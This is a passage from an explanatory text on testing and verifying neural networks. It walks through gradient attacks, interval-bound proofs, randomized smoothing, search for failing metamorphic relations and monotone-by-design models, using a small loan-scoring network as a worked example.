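The bound also applies only to violations of that relation on inputs like those sampled, so it does not cover errors that the model repeats in both answers. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 independent inputs with no violations.

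## How hard can each test search for failures, and can it give a guarantee?

The 3/n bound comes from random sampling, and 1,000 random tests will usually miss a fault that affects one input in a million. A standard robustness test can search harder, because "every input within distance ε of this photograph" has an exact mathematical meaning. A tester can look for the worst input in that neighbourhood and, for some models, prove that the neighbourhood contains no failure. Such searches and proofs also work for some output-aware relations, mainly those between numbers, but the proofs so far cover small networks or narrow ranges of inputs.

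### An attack and a proof on a small network

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a tiny network that uses income a and debt b, both in units of 10,000 euros:

f(a, b) = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b).

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The bank approves a loan if the score is above zero. An applicant with income 3 and debt 1 scores 5 − 4 = 1, so the bank approves the loan. The robustness question is whether the bank would still approve it if both figures changed by up to ε.

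An attack uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each input. For this applicant it is 1 for income and −2 for debt. One step of the attack is

x ← x − η sign(∇f(x)),

where x is the pair (a, b), η is the step size and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each rate. The step therefore lowers income and raises debt by η. With η = ε = 0.4, the new figures are 2.6 and 1.4, the score is 3.8 − 4.0 = −0.2, and the bank refuses the loan. In a larger network the gradient varies from place to place, so the attack takes many small steps and moves the input back whenever it leaves the neighbourhood. It can still miss the worst input, so a failed attack proves nothing.

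Interval bounds can provide a proof. With ε = 0.1, income lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and debt between 0.9 and 1.1. The calculation follows these ranges through the network:

1. 2a − b lies between 5.8 − 1.1 = 4.7 and 6.2 − 0.9 = 5.3.
2. a + b lies between 3.8 and 4.2.
3. The score is therefore at least 4.7 − 4.2 = 0.5.

This covers every combination of figures in the neighbourhood, so none of them leads to a refusal. For other small values of ε, the calculation gives a lower bound of 1 − 5ε, while the true lowest score is 1 − 3ε. The proof therefore works below ε = 0.2, and refusals begin above ε = 1/3. Between these values no refusal is possible, but the bounds are too loose to show it because they combine a low income in the first step with a high income in the second, and no applicant can have both.

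Better verifiers track such dependencies or split the neighbourhood into smaller pieces. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, although verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

Randomized smoothing can handle much larger models, including image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters, because it needs only their outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common label. If that label's share p is above one half, it cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

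R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the tester estimates p from a sample.

### Turning a relation into a quantity to minimise

The same kind of search works for an order relation. The bank might require that extra income t never lowers the score, so the tester searches for the smallest value of

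m = f(a + t, b) − f(a, b).

A negative m is a violation. Suppose an applicant has an income of 1.4 and a debt of 3, and t is 0.4. When income rises, the score rises from −4.4 to −4.2, so m is 0.2 and the test passes. The gradient of m with respect to debt is −1, so the tester raises the debt by 0.3. Now the score falls from −4.7 to −4.8 when income rises, and m is −0.1. The search has found a fault among people whose debts are more than twice their income.

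Whether a gradient search finds a failure can depend on where it starts. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, small changes in either figure leave m at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to search. The tester should therefore start from many different applicants.

Other relations can be rewritten in the same way, with y as the source output and y′ as the follow-up output.

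| Output relation | Quantity to minimise (a violation if below zero) |
|---|---|
| Score must not fall | y′ − y |
| Score may change by at most δ | δ minus the size of the change |
| Score must rise by between l and u | The smaller of (y′ − y) − l and u − (y′ − y) |
| Label must change | The follow-up's highest score for any other label, minus its score for the original label |
| Results must be a subset | Minus the number of extra items |

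The last quantity changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient, and companies that sell access to a model rarely provide gradients. In either case, the tester has to search by trial and error. Any such search also favours inputs for which the relation itself is wrong, such as the pair of zeros that broke the rule about sums, because those inputs produce violations too.

### Searching for the best relations

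A tester with a long list of relations may not be able to run them all. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* used a learning program, called a contextual bandit, to choose among them. For each photograph, the bandit uses a numerical summary of the image to pick one of seven edits, such as blurring or rotation. It receives a reward if the classifier's label changes, so it gradually learns which edits tend to cause failures on which images. Turning the picture upside down, for example, made the classifier mislabel 92% of horses but only 15% of aeroplanes.

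The classifier's accuracy was 96.6% on the original CIFAR-10 images, 72.9% with randomly chosen edits, and 54.0% with edits chosen by the bandit. The bandit took 0.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.06 for random choice. The classification tests all required the label to stay the same, but a tester could also reward the bandit for finding violations of a directional relation.

In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) applied a similar idea to two language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They started with 240 relations and allowed each test to combine up to four. There are about 135 million ways to choose four relations from 240, so they used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly keep the best groups, mix them and make random changes. A good group produces many violations and uses few tokens.

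All four of their algorithms did better than random search on both sentiment analysis and summarisation. The one that found the best groups took about three times as long as the others on sentiment analysis and nearly ten times as long on summarisation. Three edits often appeared in the best groups: replacing letters with digits ("m33t" for "meet"), adding a random word and swapping in synonyms.

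Garbling a text can easily change a model's answer, so a search for violations can end up finding false alarms. To prevent this, Hyun and colleagues multiply the violation rate by the similarity between the original and edited texts. In their example, an edit with a 68% violation rate and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. An edit with a 33% rate and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, so the search ranks it higher.

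They had more difficulty when a combination included an edit that should change the answer, because the correct output relation was then unclear. They estimated from text similarity whether the combined edit preserved the meaning, but a negated sentence can be very similar to the original.

Some output relations make this guess unnecessary. If one edit should reverse a label and another should preserve it, the two together should reverse it. If two edits should each raise a score, both together should raise it. But if each edit requires only that the answer change, a tester can't infer whether the combination should change it, because the second edit may restore the original answer. A precise output relation therefore helps testers search for failures as well as judge outputs.

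### Proofs about two runs

The easiest way to prove an order relation is to fix one of the two outputs in advance. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, did this for an airborne system that looks for wildfires in infrared images. One of its networks gives a confidence score that an image contains a fire, and this score should not fall when the fire's signal gets stronger. The researchers took a real background b and a fire pattern t, and added a layer to the network that turns a single number s into the image b + s·t. The requirement is then

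f(b + s·t) − f(b + t) ≥ 0 for every s from 1 to a chosen maximum.

The second term is a fixed number, so an ordinary verifier can treat this as a question about one run with one varying input. The verifiers settled every such question in under five minutes.

Each answer covers every signal strength in the range, but only for one fire pattern on one background. It also compares each strength only with the starting point, so the proof would still succeed if the score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell to 0.7 as the signal grew. The researchers also checked that the network detects a fire at any position, blur and strength within set limits. This was much harder, with four quantities varying.

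If both inputs can vary, the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, join the copies into one larger network that takes x and x′ and returns both outputs. This turns a 2-safety property into a property of a single run. They require that

if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then x and x′ get the same label,

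where conf is the probability of the most likely label. Without the condition on confidence, almost any useful classifier would fail, because some pairs of nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary between two labels. To test fairness, the researchers use pairs of people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender but otherwise match closely.

The tested networks had at most 50 neurons. For the German Credit data, the verifier proved in about 10 seconds that changing a person's gender never changes a decision made with more than 50% confidence. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, it took 26 seconds to find a case where changing a person's ethnicity changed a label given with more than 99% confidence. It proved that no such case exists above 99.9% confidence, but this took 171 minutes, and the result may apply to very few people.

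Joining two copies is not enough if the verifier then bounds each copy separately. Banerjee and Singh (2024) explain in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* that this makes verifiers designed for single runs imprecise. In the loan network, if income and debt can each range from 0 to 5, separate bounds put every score between −10 and 10, which allows two scores to differ by as much as 20.

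Tracking the difference between the two runs through the network gives a much better result. If income rises by 0.4, then 2a − b rises by 0.8 and a + b rises by 0.4. A ReLU can reduce a rise but cannot enlarge it or turn it into a fall. The first ReLU's output therefore rises by between 0 and 0.8 and the second's by between 0 and 0.4, so the score changes by between −0.4 and 0.8. This proves that the extra income cannot change any applicant's score by more than 0.8. It does not prove that the score never falls, and the search above showed that it sometimes does.

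*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that tries to prove that if no input element differs by more than ε between two runs, a chosen output differs by at most δ. SABRE builds on RaVeN, an earlier tool of this type, and takes over when RaVeN's bounds are too loose. It picks a neuron and considers separately the cases where the neuron's value is higher in the first run and where it is higher in the second, then repeats this until the bounds are tight enough or time runs out.

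| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% |
| Handwritten digits, simpler network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% |

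Overall, the two tools solved 319 of 817 problems (39%), with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. The networks tested are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of parameters. Fukuda and colleagues call the property "global robustness", but for the image networks they required both inputs to lie in a small box around one starting image. In the digit and photograph tests, no pixel could differ from the starting image by more than 12 of 256 brightness levels.

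Despite these difficulties, order relations are not always harder to prove than robustness. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that for ReLU networks, checking monotonicity (that raising an input never lowers the output) has the same worst-case complexity as checking that an output stays within a given range. The computation needed in practice depends more on how many inputs can vary and over what range.

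For smooth networks, a tester can also prove monotonicity from the rate at which the output changes with an input. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a method for finding a radius around a point within which this rate stays positive. If the rate is 0.6 at the point and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive within a radius of 0.6/2 = 0.3. To prove monotonicity across a whole region, the tester has to cover it with areas of this kind, which takes far more points as the number of inputs grows.

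### What a pass is worth

A certificate rules out every failure of one property in one region, while a random sample covers a much wider range of inputs but can miss rare failures. Christakis and colleagues ran 5,000 tests for each property. Even if the tests were independent and a property passed them all, by the 3/n rule there could still be up to 600 violations in a million loan applications.

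A search that finds no failures falls between the two. It is usually better evidence than the same number of random tests, but the 3/n rule does not apply because the inputs are not random. For the same reason, the bandit's high failure rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would see an error.

Robustness testing therefore offers stronger guarantees about a narrower property, while testers mostly check wider relations by sampling. The main exceptions are relations whose inputs have a simple mathematical description, as in the wildfire system. The set of all sentences that mean the opposite of a given sentence has no such description, and neither does the set of all its paraphrases, so even an ordinary stability test on text often has to rely on samples.

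If the tester limits the edits to a fixed list, exhaustive testing can replace a proof. Three words with five approved synonyms each give 6³ = 216 versions of a sentence, including the original. Running a deterministic model on all of them shows whether the expected relation holds for every edit on the list. This works whether the output is supposed to stay the same or change. Ten such words give about 60 million versions, so the tester has to sample or search instead.

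### Models that satisfy a relation by design

A developer can also build a network so that it cannot violate a chosen relation. In the loan network, income has a positive weight in a + b, but the score subtracts that part, so extra income can lower the score. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method that controls the signs of the weights. Inputs that should raise the output get only positive or zero weights, and inputs that should lower it get only negative or zero ones. If all later weights are also positive or zero and the activation functions never decrease, extra income can never lower the score, for any applicant and any amount.

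With common activation functions such as ReLU, the simplest version of this design can only produce an output that follows a straight line or curves upwards as income rises. It cannot represent a score that rises steeply at low incomes and then levels off, which a bank might reasonably want.

Newer designs remove this limit. The network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) takes the minimum of several increasing parts, so it can represent a function such as min(a, 5), which rises with income a up to 5 and then stays flat. The paper proves that the design can approximate a broad class of monotone functions, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for networks with constrained weights. These proofs show that a suitable network exists, but training may not find it, so a developer still has to measure any loss of accuracy.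 The constraint also does harm if the relation has real exceptions. For instance, an implausibly high declared income might be a sign of fraud, but a monotone model could never lower the score because of it.

Equivariance can also be partly built in. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so its output shifts when the image shifts, except at the edges. Later reductions in resolution can break this property, which is why blurring before them helped the object detectors described earlier.

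Some relations can even be imposed on an existing model from outside. Suppose f(A, B) is a model's score for the claim that A is older than B. The developer can use

g(A, B) = f(A, B) − f(B, A)

instead, which always changes sign when the names are swapped. This costs a second run and works for any model that gives a score, including a language model. But g can still pick the younger person in both orders. A test that swaps the names can then find only programming errors in g, so the tester needs labels or a different relation to find out whether the model knows who is older.
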